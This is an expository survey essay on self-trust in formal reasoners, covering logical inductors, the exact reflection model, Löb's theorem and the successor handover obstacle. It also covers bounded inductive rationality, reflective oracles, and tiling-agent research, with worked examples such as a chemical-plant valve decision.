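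The paper proves that any assignment that is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. PA proves or disproves every claim that a finite calculation can check. The Gaifman condition then fixes the probability that some number has a checkable property, and repeating this step extends the result to increasingly complex sentences. As with Gaifman and Snir's probabilities, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so P_∞ must violate the Gaifman condition.

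Without the Gaifman condition, definable assignments exist. We can go through all the sentences in order, accepting each one unless PA and the sentences accepted so far refute it. Giving accepted sentences probability 1 and the rest 0 produces a coherent assignment. Evidence can't change this assignment, because all its probabilities are 0 or 1, but it can change a weighted average of several such assignments.

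The paper also proves that no coherent assignment over PA can be any easier to compute. In particular, no program can approximate one from below, with guesses that only ever rise towards the correct probability. A lower bound on the probability of ¬φ gives an upper bound on the probability of φ, so the program's guesses for the two sentences would together close in on the exact value. The assignment would then be computable, which is impossible. It follows that no exact model over PA can be approximated from below, which settles a question that *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* had left open with the remark that it might be easy.

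*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* argues that limit-computable probabilities, which a program can reach only in the limit, are as useless to finite reasoners as probabilities that arithmetic can't define at all. At any finite step, we don't know how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about the long run, but they often know how fast their estimates improve. Limit-computability doesn't guarantee any rate of improvement.

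If that is right, P_∞'s failure to reflect on itself matters very little in practice, because nobody could have used P_∞ anyway. Nobody could use the exact model to get numbers either, but the argument doesn't apply to using it as a standard.

The paper ends by calling for a computable probability that learns logical facts, and suggests building one from worlds that needn't be logically possible. It doesn't discuss logical induction, but a logical inductor's daily prices, with their plausible but sometimes impossible worlds, fit that description quite well.

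### Dated and undated questions

The exact model concerns an undated question, "what is my probability for this sentence?", while the theorems about logical inductors concern dated questions about the inductor's price on day n or day f(n). Both approaches give the liar 0.5, as noted earlier, but in response to different questions. The undated question for P_∞ is expressed by U, which may have the wrong probability forever.

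Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's beliefs about programs that never stop are divided in a similar way to its beliefs about the consistency of PA. For any computable function g, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to such a program stopping within g(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows. But if PA can't prove that the program runs forever, the limit probability that it eventually stops remains above 0.

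This affects questions about the inductor itself. Suppose its price for φ will never again rise above 0.9, but PA can't prove this. A program could check the price each day and stop if it exceeds 0.9. The inductor learns not to expect the program to stop within any computable period, but it may permanently assign a 30% probability to the program stopping eventually.

One can reasonably argue that a designed system needs only the dated answers. It acts at particular times, using the probabilities it has then. If it needs to predict whether its probabilities will change, it can predict them for tomorrow or for the day its decision takes effect. It never has to act on P_∞(U), and no market could pay out on a bet about that value.

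The opposing argument is that attaching a date to the question avoids answering it. In the post, Garrabrant treats beliefs about the limit as worth having, and asks whether self-trust has a version for P_∞ and whether some simple extra condition on logical inductors would guarantee everything we might want from such beliefs. A system might want to defer to what it would conclude after unlimited thought, or to adopt a rule permanently, and no computable deadline covers either case. In the example above, a system considering a permanent rule would keep allowing for a 30% risk of something that never happens.

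The case for dated questions seems convincing for decisions with a deadline. It is weaker for permanent decisions, but the exact model only partly solves that problem. The model has no daily prices, so it can't be used to determine whether a price will ever rise again, and it doesn't determine the probabilities of arithmetical claims that its base theory can't settle. It provides undated self-knowledge about a single fixed assignment, but no general belief that this self-knowledge is accurate.

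The assignment in *Existence of distributions that are expectation reflective and know it* goes further in one respect. It is right about itself on average and certain that it is, although nobody had checked the proof when it was posted. Garrabrant asked for a logical inductor that is right about its own limit in roughly this sense, but neither the post nor its comments provide one.

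## What long-run guarantees say about a particular day

If an AI system has to make a decision on Friday, its beliefs about itself need to be accurate on Friday. The theorems about a logical inductor's self-knowledge only describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity.

### An inductor that is wrong about itself for a million days

Suppose we take any logical inductor, set all its prices on the first million days to 0, and leave its later prices unchanged. On each of those million days, the altered inductor gives probability 0 to the claim "my price for φ today is below 0.5", which is true for every φ. It also gives probability 0 to "φ or not φ".

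The altered sequence is still a logical inductor, by a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Closure under Finite Perturbations.

Suppose a trader exploits the altered market. We build a new trader that uses the same formulas but treats the altered market's early prices as fixed numbers. The prices must be fixed because the formulas can keep referring to them forever. For example, the old trader might buy a number of shares each day equal to the day-1 price of φ, which is 0 in one market and perhaps 0.4 in the other. The new trader stores only finitely many prices, so it is still efficient. In the original market, it makes exactly the trades that the old trader makes in the altered one. It pays different prices for the trades of the first million days, but this changes its net worth by a bounded amount, so its gains are still unbounded and its losses still bounded. It therefore exploits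 the original market, which is impossible.

A trader in the altered market can get a free share in "φ or not φ" every day and have a million dollars by day 1,000,001. The criterion allows this because the profit is finite. The introspection and Self-Trust theorems also hold for the altered inductor, because the error terms in these theorems can be too large to rule anything out for the first million days.

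The argument works for any number of days, so every finite record of prices, however inaccurate, is the beginning of some logical inductor. An engineer with ten years of a system's prices couldn't tell from them alone whether the system met the criterion. The criterion does exclude errors that recur forever. If "φ or not φ" had a price of 0 on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, a trader could buy it each time and exploit the market.

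The exact reflection principle is a more useful test here, because it applies to a single probability assignment. The altered inductor fails it on day 1. But no computable set of prices passes the exact test, so a designer would have to choose tolerances, such as a margin of 0.001 and an error of 0.01. The introspection theorem has the right form for such a test, but it doesn't specify when a system will start to pass.

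### No computable waiting period

Nobody would deliberately build the altered inductor. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that even for a sensible inductor whose program we know, we can't in general calculate how long to wait before relying on it.

The price of every theorem of PA approaches 1. So there is a function f that takes any sentence φ and margin ε and gives a day such that, if PA proves φ, the price of φ is above 1 − ε on every later day. The result called Uncomputable Convergence Rates shows that no program computes such a function.

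Suppose a program did. Given any sentence φ, we could run two searches at the same time:

1. Look for a proof of φ in PA.
2. Look for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If PA proves φ, the first search succeeds, and the second can't succeed because of how we defined f. If PA doesn't prove φ, the first search never succeeds. But the limit price of φ is below 1 by Non-Dogmatism, so for some b the price is eventually always below 1 − 1/b, and the second search succeeds. We could therefore determine whether φ is a theorem by seeing which search succeeds, but no program can do this for every sentence.

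Any function that is always at least as large as f also gives a safe waiting period, so it can't be computable either. For example, if we wait 2^(2^m) days for a sentence of m symbols, there will be some theorem and some margin for which the inductor still doesn't assign a high enough probability. The same is true of any other computable rule.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof applies to any reasoner whose prices are computable and approach 1 for every theorem and a limit below 1 for every other sentence. Even an ordinary theorem prover has the same problem, since no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof.

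*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) finds a similar obstacle in markets generally. It describes markets whose price on date n depends on running some program for n steps. Every price is computable, but no algorithm can decide for all such markets whether a given event will ever happen, and we can't confirm by any finite date that an initial guess is final. We can still check by simulation how a strategy performed over a period that has ended. A designer could likewise check an inductor's past beliefs about its own prices, though a good record wouldn't guarantee accurate beliefs the next day.

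### Waiting for self-knowledge

That defence doesn't cover claims about the inductor's own prices. A finite calculation determines whether the price of φ on day n was above 0.7, so such claims are decidable. Even so, no program can compute a waiting period for every efficient list of such claims. The paper by Garrabrant and colleagues doesn't state this, but a short argument proves it for their algorithm.

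Some programs efficiently list, for each day, one true claim about the inductor's prices on that day. The prices of the claims on any such list approach 1, so after some day they all stay above one half. Suppose a program B could calculate such a day from the code of any of these listing programs.

We can write a listing program M that uses its own code, by a construction much like the diagonal lemma. On day n, M runs B on M's code for n steps. Until B finishes, M lists an obvious truth, such as "my price for '0 = 0' today is at most 1". Once B has finished and the day B calculated has passed, M does one long calculation to work out the inductor's prices for the current day and find a true claim about them that has a price of 0. Such a claim always exists, because the algorithm gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences each day, while "my price for φ today is at most 1" is true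 for infinitely many sentences φ. M lists that claim and then goes back to listing obvious truths.

B's answer is therefore wrong for M. The long calculation doesn't make M inefficient, because M does it only once, and a polynomial time limit can allow for any fixed amount of extra time.

M is a contrived list, and someone might study a more useful list closely and find a safe waiting period for it. But no general method can find one for every list.

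### What the algorithm adds to the criterion

The algorithm's construction gives a numerical limit on a trader's gains, which the criterion alone doesn't. The firm that combines all the traders gains at most $1. If the kth trader never loses as much as b dollars, the firm also gains at least 2^(−k−b) times that trader's gain, minus $2. The trader therefore never gains more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, not counting trades before day k, when the firm starts running it.

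For the 20th trader with a budget of $1, this limit is about $6.3 million. If that trader's strategy is to buy "φ or not φ" whenever its price is low, the limit would still allow a million days at a price of 0. Most traders come far later than 20th. If the algorithm lists programs by length, a 30-bit program could be roughly the billionth trader, and its limit would have about 300 million digits. A designer could choose weights that shrink more slowly, since the proof only requires the weighted budgets to have a finite total.

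This limit applies to money rather than time. A trader that bets on a slow calculation may have to wait for the prover to settle one bet before it can afford another, so it can't profit from errors in between.

The algorithm's running time is also a problem. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries possible prices. They also call it "abysmal". With only 30 sentences, the algorithm may have to check more than a billion combinations of truth values for each list of prices it tries. We also can't direct the algorithm to work mainly on a question that matters, such as Goldbach's conjecture or how reliable its own prices will be on Friday.

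Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices take to settle, but they leave it to others to quantify. A theorem in the forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows why counting days can be misleading. The prices of an ordinary logical inductor on days 2^(2^n) form a new logical inductor that even traders with exponential time can't exploit. The new inductor's first five days are days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4,294,967,296 of the original. A calculation that takes exponential time in n is fast compared with 2^(2^n), so an efficient trader in the original market can finish it by day 2^(2^n).

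The new inductor may seem to learn in far fewer days, but its prices come from the same computation. A guarantee of accuracy by day 5 therefore means little unless we also know how long day 5 takes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks, and suggests adding them as an improvement.

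### The comparison with Solomonoff

Garrabrant and colleagues can reply with their comparison of logical induction to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about its observations, favours simple ones and updates on the evidence. Practical machine learning methods also consult many experts, reward accurate ones and penalise complexity, and Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will inspire practical methods too. Supporters of the exact model also cannot fairly object that the algorithm is slow, since the exact model provides no algorithm.

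The comparison is fair as far as purpose goes, but Solomonoff's theory has an explicit limit on total error. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) gives the standard result for a computable sequence of bits. The error on each bit is 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the correct value. If the shortest program for the sequence has k bits, these errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 693 plus the constant. Ignoring the constant, the predictor can give the correct value a probability of one half or less on at most about 1,386 bits, however long the sequence is.

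We can't tell from this limit when the mistakes will happen either. A short program can output zeros for an enormously long time and then switch to ones, so the predictor would make an error very late. Solomonoff's theory therefore also lacks a guarantee for a particular day, but the length of the program the predictor has to learn limits its total error.

A logical inductor's task is more like finding a pattern in part of a sequence. Suppose every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern. An earlier theorem showed that Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns to predict the copied bits, but it relied on a privately communicated proof and gave no rate. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* gives upper bounds for cases like this that grow exponentially with k, and it isn't known whether polynomial bounds hold. The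 limit on a trader's gains in the logical induction algorithm would also grow exponentially with program length if the weights were based on that length, so the two theories seem closer on this harder task than the first result suggests.

An explicit bound on error is possible even for a predictor whose world may contain predictors like itself. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle has a finite total expected excess error relative to a model that obeys known limits on the probability of each next bit. But the predictor needs the oracle, so the result doesn't give a designer a program to run.

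### Bounded versions

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) study repeated choices instead of a market in sentences. In each round, an agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, between 0 and 1. The agent also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward.

The criterion has two parts. First, the agent's estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must justify rejecting it by testing its recommendations again and again and finding that the rewards fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

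An auction can produce such an agent. In each round the hypotheses bid for control, and none can bid more than its current wealth. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again.

This takes much less computation than searching for market prices. If the hypotheses take about g(t) steps in round t, the agent takes about g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as we like as long as it grows without limit. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, the agent can't be as fast as its hypotheses.

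The auction also gives a guarantee for a particular date. No hypothesis can spend more than it has, so the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards in total by more than the total allowance. One suggested allowance gives hypothesis i an amount of 1/(n × i²) in round n, which adds up to about 24 across all hypotheses over the first million rounds. By then, the agent's estimates have exceeded its rewards by at most about 0.000024 per round on average.

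However, this is only an average, so large overestimates in some rounds can cancel out large underestimates in others. We also can't tell from it when the agent will start choosing well. The criterion is as insensitive to early errors as logical induction is. If an agent meets the criterion, it still does after we change its estimates in the first million rounds, as long as its choices and rewards stay the same.

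The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues handles a choice that works like the liar sentence. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the certain payment, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew what it would choose, and always chose what it believed was best, would contradict itself. Their agent learns to take the certain payment in all but a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. But they don't prove an introspection theorem, and they leave open whether a modified criterion could imply coherence properties like those of logical inductors. They also write that a theory of how best to use a fixed amount of computing on any given problem "cannot exist".

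A smaller market might give more explicit results about self-knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, then using a standard method such as gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. They think whether this would work well is an empirical question.

Their proof suggests what we could guarantee for such a market. Suppose it has 1,000 equally weighted traders with a budget of $1 each, and its prices keep their average gain below $1. Together the traders gain less than $1,000, and any 999 of them can lose at most $999, so no single trader can gain $2,000. Suppose one trader looks for claims about the market's own prices that are mispriced by enough to earn it at least 5 cents, and bets on one at a time. It will win fewer than 40,000 such bets, however long the market runs. This explicitly limits the market's errors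 about its own prices, but it covers only the kinds of error that some trader looks for, and not those that occur while that trader is waiting for a bet to be settled.

Levine describes a finite version of trust based on proofs, but how long the proofs must be is still unknown. FairBot is a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, two copies of FairBot cooperate. Andrew Critch's version searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, and two copies cooperate if that length is large enough. Levine asks how large it has to be and, more generally, how long the shortest proof of φ might be, given a proof of "if PA proves φ, then φ" with a certain number of symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would give a specific length that is sufficient, whereas the current argument shows only that some length is.

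Designers need a similar result for introspection, with a known margin, error and amount of computation for at least one useful list of questions about a reasoner's current probabilities. Nobody seems to have proved one yet.

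## Whether either kind of self-trust is enough for an AI that acts

The exact model and the logical inductor are both theories of belief, but an AI system also has to choose actions, which may include whether to leave later decisions to a changed version of itself. A third view is that neither theory yet gives such a system a usable model of itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) come close to stating this view in *Understanding Trust*. They would like their agents to reason about their own expectations within the 2013 framework, but this isn't computationally feasible. They start instead from logical induction, which they write "does not give us everything we need".

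The best argument that neither kind of self-trust is enough is that an agent can trust its later beliefs completely and still not trust its later choices. Demski and colleagues discuss a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, paying would only lose it $10, so an agent that maximises its expected money at each moment refuses. Before the toss, the agent would make its later self pay if it could, even though neither is wrong about any probability.

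### Löb's theorem and the handover obstacle

The problem of trusting a successor first came up for agents that act on proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes a sequence of agents, from work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which each agent builds the next only after proving that this will achieve a goal.

Suppose the first agent and its successor both rely on PA, and the successor takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe. The first agent can read the successor's code, so it knows this rule. To conclude that the successor will be safe, it must also prove, for every action b that the successor might take,

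if PA proves "b is safe", then b is safe.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional only if it already proves that b is safe. The first agent would therefore have to work out in advance that every action the successor might take is safe, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

The proof of Löb's theorem has the same structure as the probabilistic derivation discussed earlier. Write □φ for "PA proves φ", and suppose PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence M for which PA proves M ↔ (□M → φ).

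1. If PA proves M, it also proves □M → φ. It can confirm its own proof of M, so it proves □M, and therefore φ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □M → □φ.
2. Combined with □φ → φ, this gives □M → φ, which is equivalent to M. So PA proves M.
3. PA can then prove □M, and φ follows from step 2.

An agent can still approve a successor that relies on a weaker system. For example, an agent that uses PA plus an axiom scheme that whatever PA proves is true might build a successor that uses PA alone. But that successor can't approve another one that uses PA, so each new successor has to use a weaker system than the last.

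The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. A logic of knowledge usually includes the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this axiom. By Löb's argument, the agent then knows every sentence, including contradictions. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

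Approving one judgement by a successor is easier than approving every judgement it might make. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, uses this difference to suggest a restricted successor, which searches for proofs but doesn't act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. The restriction avoids a full handover, so it doesn't help an agent that needs one.

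*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) takes another approach, in which the first agent proves that safety proofs will exist later instead of proving safety directly. It can do this by reading the successor's code, since the successor won't act without a proof. It never has to prove that PA's proofs are correct. The designers still have to believe that they are, but they already had to believe this to trust the first agent.

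### Replacing proof with probability

The obstacle also affects an agent that has no successor. In the post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, an AI considers replacing its deduction engine with a random guesser to save energy. Suppose it will later choose between two boxes. The engine is worth keeping if box A is better whenever the engine concludes that it is. By Löb's theorem, an engine that proved this would also prove that box A is better, without any information about the boxes.

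A commenter objected that the AI can work out that random choices usually turn out worse than reasoned ones. But this comparison assumes that the reasoned choices will be good, which is the claim in question.

An AI that believed itself perfectly calibrated would give "at time T I will give A probability p, and A is true" exactly p times the probability it gives "at time T I will give A probability p". The post's author thinks Löb's theorem rules this out for any AI capable of complicated reasoning, because with p = 1 the AI would be certain that if it becomes certain of A, then A is true. The author therefore asks whether the AI could consistently hold a looser belief, in which p may be off by 0.01, and whether that would be enough for it to keep its engine. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved that logical inductors have a property close to the looser one, with gradual cutoffs on the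 probability instead of sharp ones and a fixed error instead of a proportional one.

Using probability may also make it unnecessary to overcome the original obstacle. In a discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research partners, Demski reports losing interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. Demski would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove that every action satisfies some condition.

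Hibbard makes a related objection that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they depend on assumptions about how likely its observations were and how reliable its memory is. If so, the lack of a proof isn't a special weakness of probabilistic self-trust. The harder question is whether that kind of trust is enough for making decisions.

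### The two tests from 2013

Yudkowsky cautioned in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the 2013 theorem didn't resolve the obstacle. He wanted a computable version of the theory and a worked account of a self-modifying agent using it before anyone concluded that the obstacle was resolved.

Logical induction passes the first test if a replacement for the 2013 theory counts. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is computable, but it isn't strictly a version of that theory, because its limit doesn't satisfy the exact reflection principle. The limit-computable exact model is closer to what Yudkowsky asked for, but an agent could at least run the logical induction algorithm, given an enormous amount of time.

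The self-trust theorems don't pass the second test, because none of them includes an agent that acts. We can add one to see how far the theorems apply.

### A handover on day n

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and must decide on each occasion n whether to open a valve. A slow simulation determines whether opening it is safe, and φ_n is the claim that the simulation outputs "safe" for occasion n. Opening the valve scores 10 points if φ_n is true and −90 if it is false, and leaving it shut scores 0, so opening it is worthwhile only if φ_n is more than 90% likely.

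On day n the agent's logical inductor gives φ_n a probability of 0.7. Opening the valve then would score 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90 = −20 on average. The agent can instead let its day-f(n) self decide. The later self will leave the valve shut if its probability for φ_n is 0.95 or less, and open it if the probability is 0.96 or more. In between, the chance that it opens the valve rises steadily from 0 to 1. This chance is the continuous indicator I_n from the Self-Trust theorem.

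Suppose the day-n inductor expects the later price to be 0.98 with probability 0.6 and 0.28 with probability 0.4, which averages 0.7. The expected value of I_n is then 0.6. By Self-Trust, the expected value of φ_n × I_n is at least 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, minus an error ε_n. The expected score from handing over is

10 × E(φ_n × I_n) − 90 × [E(I_n) − E(φ_n × I_n)] = 100 × E(φ_n × I_n) − 90 × E(I_n),

which is at least 57 − 54 − 100ε_n = 3 − 100ε_n.

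So the agent should hand over if the error is below 0.03. This is an achievement, since the agent can approve decisions that it can't yet predict without proving that its later reasoning is sound. But the theorem doesn't give a day by which the error will be that small. An error of 0.03 in a probability is worth 3 points here, which is the whole guaranteed gain. If an accident lost the agent 9,000 points instead of 90, it would need a much stricter threshold and a much smaller error.

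The inductor supplied only the expectations in this calculation. We supplied the options, their scores and the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected score. A logical inductor only makes predictions, so it can't be a self-modifying agent until someone adds a method of making decisions.

### When the action changes the answer

The valve calculation depends on the assumption that opening the valve has no effect on the simulation's answer. At a given price, φ_n is then just as likely to be true whether or not the later self opens the valve.

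Now replace φ_n with S_n, the claim that a storage tank won't overflow on day f(n), and suppose the tank overflows exactly when the valve opens. The later self applies the same rule to the price of S_n, choosing at random in a way no efficient trader can predict. The price settles near 0.9505. At that price, the valve has about a 5% chance of opening, so the tank has about a 95% chance of not overflowing, which matches the price.

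The later belief is accurate, and Self-Trust still holds, because S_n is at least 95% likely given its price. But S_n is always false when the valve opens. The later self opens the valve about 5% of the time and loses 90 points when it does, so it scores about −4.5 on average, compared with 0 for leaving the valve shut.

A sharp rule does no better. If the later self opens the valve exactly when the price is at least 0.95, S_n becomes a liar sentence with a threshold of 0.95, and about 5% of these sentences are false on widely spaced days.

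The day-n agent may still avoid this mistake. If PA can prove what the programs for the agent and the plant do, it can prove that the tank overflows whenever the valve opens. The inductor will learn to give a price near 0 to "the valve opens and the tank doesn't overflow", and can then predict the bad average score. So the agent needs knowledge of how its actions affect the plant, which Self-Trust doesn't supply.

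In other cases, a belief makes itself true. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that has to press a red or a green button twice. At the second press, the agent has forgotten its first choice but is told that this is the second press. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that at each press, the agent is 80% sure that its other press is red. Pressing red is then worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red both times.

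Its expectation was right, and a trader who had bet against it would have lost money. The logical induction criterion penalises beliefs that traders can exploit, so it doesn't push the agent towards the better outcome. The exact reflection principle doesn't either, since it allows a sentence equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is at least 0.5" to have probability 1 or 0.

### Actions the agent never takes

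To compare its options, an agent has to estimate what would happen if it took each one, including those it will reject. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* showed how this can go wrong in the exact model. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "my probability for G is below 0.1", so that G has probability 0.1. The agent can choose $5 for certain, or a gamble that pays $10 if G is false and nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected value is $9.

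The commenter described an exact model in which the agent nevertheless takes the $5. The agent is certain that it will take the $5 and that its probability of gambling is smaller than any positive margin. It also believes that G is more than 50% likely if it gambles. The gamble therefore looks worth less than $5, so the agent turns it down, as it expected to. The probability of G given that the agent gambles is a ratio of two numbers that may both be infinitesimal, and the exact reflection principle doesn't determine such ratios.

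Another participant in the discussion had found similar problems. It would be difficult to require an agent to describe itself accurately on the assumption that it takes an action it rejects. Such an agent would have to conclude that it was making a bad choice, although by design it only makes choices it considers best.

A logical inductor has the same difficulty with ordinary small numbers. Suppose the price of "I gamble" is 0.0001 and the price of "I gamble and G is true" is 0.00008. The ratio is 0.8, so the gamble looks bad. If the agent never gambles, both shares are worthless, and a trader can make at most a tiny amount by correcting the ratio.

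The agents in Oesterheld and colleagues' paper are less vulnerable to this, because they must keep testing options that seem promising. But some options are too dangerous to test. An agent can't find out what its successor would do without handing over control, and a single bad handover may be irreversible.

### Exact fixed points for agents that face their equals

In games between equally capable players, exact fixed points have already produced theorems about agents that choose. If each player simulates the other to predict its move, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither simulation finishes.

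In *Topological truth predicates*, Fallenstein (2014) proposed a solution inspired partly by Christiano's reflection principle and partly by game theory. It uses the same fixed-point theorem as the 2013 proof. An agent asks an oracle which of two actions has the higher expected payoff and takes that action. If the payoffs are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

For example, in the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. No pair of predictable choices is stable, because one player would always want to switch. But if the oracle makes each player choose heads half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. All the oracle's answers are then correct, including the random ones.

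In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced the reflective oracles described earlier, which compare a program's chance of producing some output with a threshold. A program can use one to estimate its own chance of any output without simulating itself. It first checks whether the chance is above one half, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Twenty checks narrow the chance to an interval about a millionth wide. As in the exact model, the program can estimate the chance as closely as needed but can't rely on learning the exact value.

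These oracles helped to solve what game theorists call the grain of truth problem. A player who uses Bayesian reasoning learns to predict the others only if its initial beliefs give some probability to what they actually do. We therefore want a set of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe that everyone's strategy comes from that set. Small examples are easy to find, such as the set of strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until some chosen round, then defect, and respond to any earlier defection by defecting forever. A player who expects the other to use one of these has a best response of the same kind, but this set suits only a single, known game.

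Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a much larger set by giving all the players the same reflective oracle. They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, although the 2015 construction had looked far less computable. Because a reflective oracle may answer some questions at random, it can't be used to solve the halting problem.

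Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, completed and extended this work. They prove that some limit-computable strategies work in any computable game, even if the players don't know which game they're in. For any positive margin, the chance that a given player's strategy is within that margin of the best response approaches 1. The players explore by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, according to their current beliefs, and acting as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own behaviour, which is close to what a designer would want from a self-model.

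Logical induction has no comparable theorem about agents playing games. The game theorem also weakens the third view, because it shows that exact self-reference can support a theory of action. But the players must share one oracle, which selects a single consistent set of predictions for all of them, and separately built systems would have no obvious way to agree on an oracle. Nobody could run the strategies exactly either, for the same reason nobody could run the limit-computable exact model.

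In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski also objects that reflective oracles amount to "prophecy", because a computation with such an oracle can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. It is easy to trust someone if you can foresee everything they will do, but an agent usually builds a successor because it can't work out in advance what the successor should do.

### Research on trusting a successor

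Demski and colleagues call a set of properties "tiling" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. They say one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They prove tiling theorems for updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning about its present situation. In counterfactual mugging, such an agent pays the $10, so its earlier self has no reason to rewrite it.

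Their first theorem is simple but unrealistic. If the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in one calculation at the start, and its reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks, it gains nothing by modifying itself. But it has then already made every decision, so it has no later reasoning to trust.

A more realistic theorem covers agents that make each decision separately. The agent has to know what rule it will use later, but not what it will do. But the theorem needs several strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and the agent must expect its separate decisions to fit together. It must also either know in advance how good its later choice will be or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare knowing this in advance to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

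Replacing the ideal agent in this theorem with a logical inductor creates two problems. Updateless decision theory relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so following the commitments it would have made on day 1 could be disastrous. The second problem is that at any time, the inductor has given probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of those probabilities would be much longer than any sentence it has priced. So the inductor does not yet have the probabilities that the decision theory needs for the belief states it might be in. Demski and colleagues describe unpublished work in which Sam Eisenstat proposes a modified inductor to deal with this.

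The unsigned note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* goes further towards passing Yudkowsky's second test. It combines Eisenstat's modified inductor with the kind of agent that Oesterheld and colleagues studied, and argues that the agent's average preference for modifying itself shrinks to zero over many rounds. One version of the result needs few assumptions about how the agent's choices interact, but it requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions forever, though less and less often. In the chemical plant, the agent would sometimes have to open the valve when it expects an accident. As in the 2025 theorem, each modification changes only one decision, and the successor has to use the same inductor.

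Demski has since relaxed another assumption. The earlier theorems treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works as intended. *Understanding Trust project update*, from January 2026, describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This matters because an agent's hardware can fail, or the agent can damage it while doing something else. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) had already argued in *Embedded Agency* that an agent's future self is just another part of its environment. They also describe a problem that accurate beliefs wouldn't fix: a successor may fail to pursue the agent's goals, even without malice, if the agent can't specify exactly what it wants.

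According to *Abram Demski*, from the research training programme MATS, Demski's current project uses two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. The project is about when the first should trust the second. MATS presents this as a step closer to what happens in AI laboratories and suggests that it could eventually lead to engineering advice. Demski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tiling theorems still had a long way to go before they could offer significant practical advice.

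Self-Trust doesn't cover a second inductor that runs a different program. Knowing that the second system is a logical inductor isn't enough reason for the first to trust it, since a logical inductor can be wrong about almost everything for its first million days. Before handing over to that particular successor, the first system would need evidence about it, such as its record on questions whose answers are now known, and some reason to expect it to stay as accurate once the handover gives it new powers.
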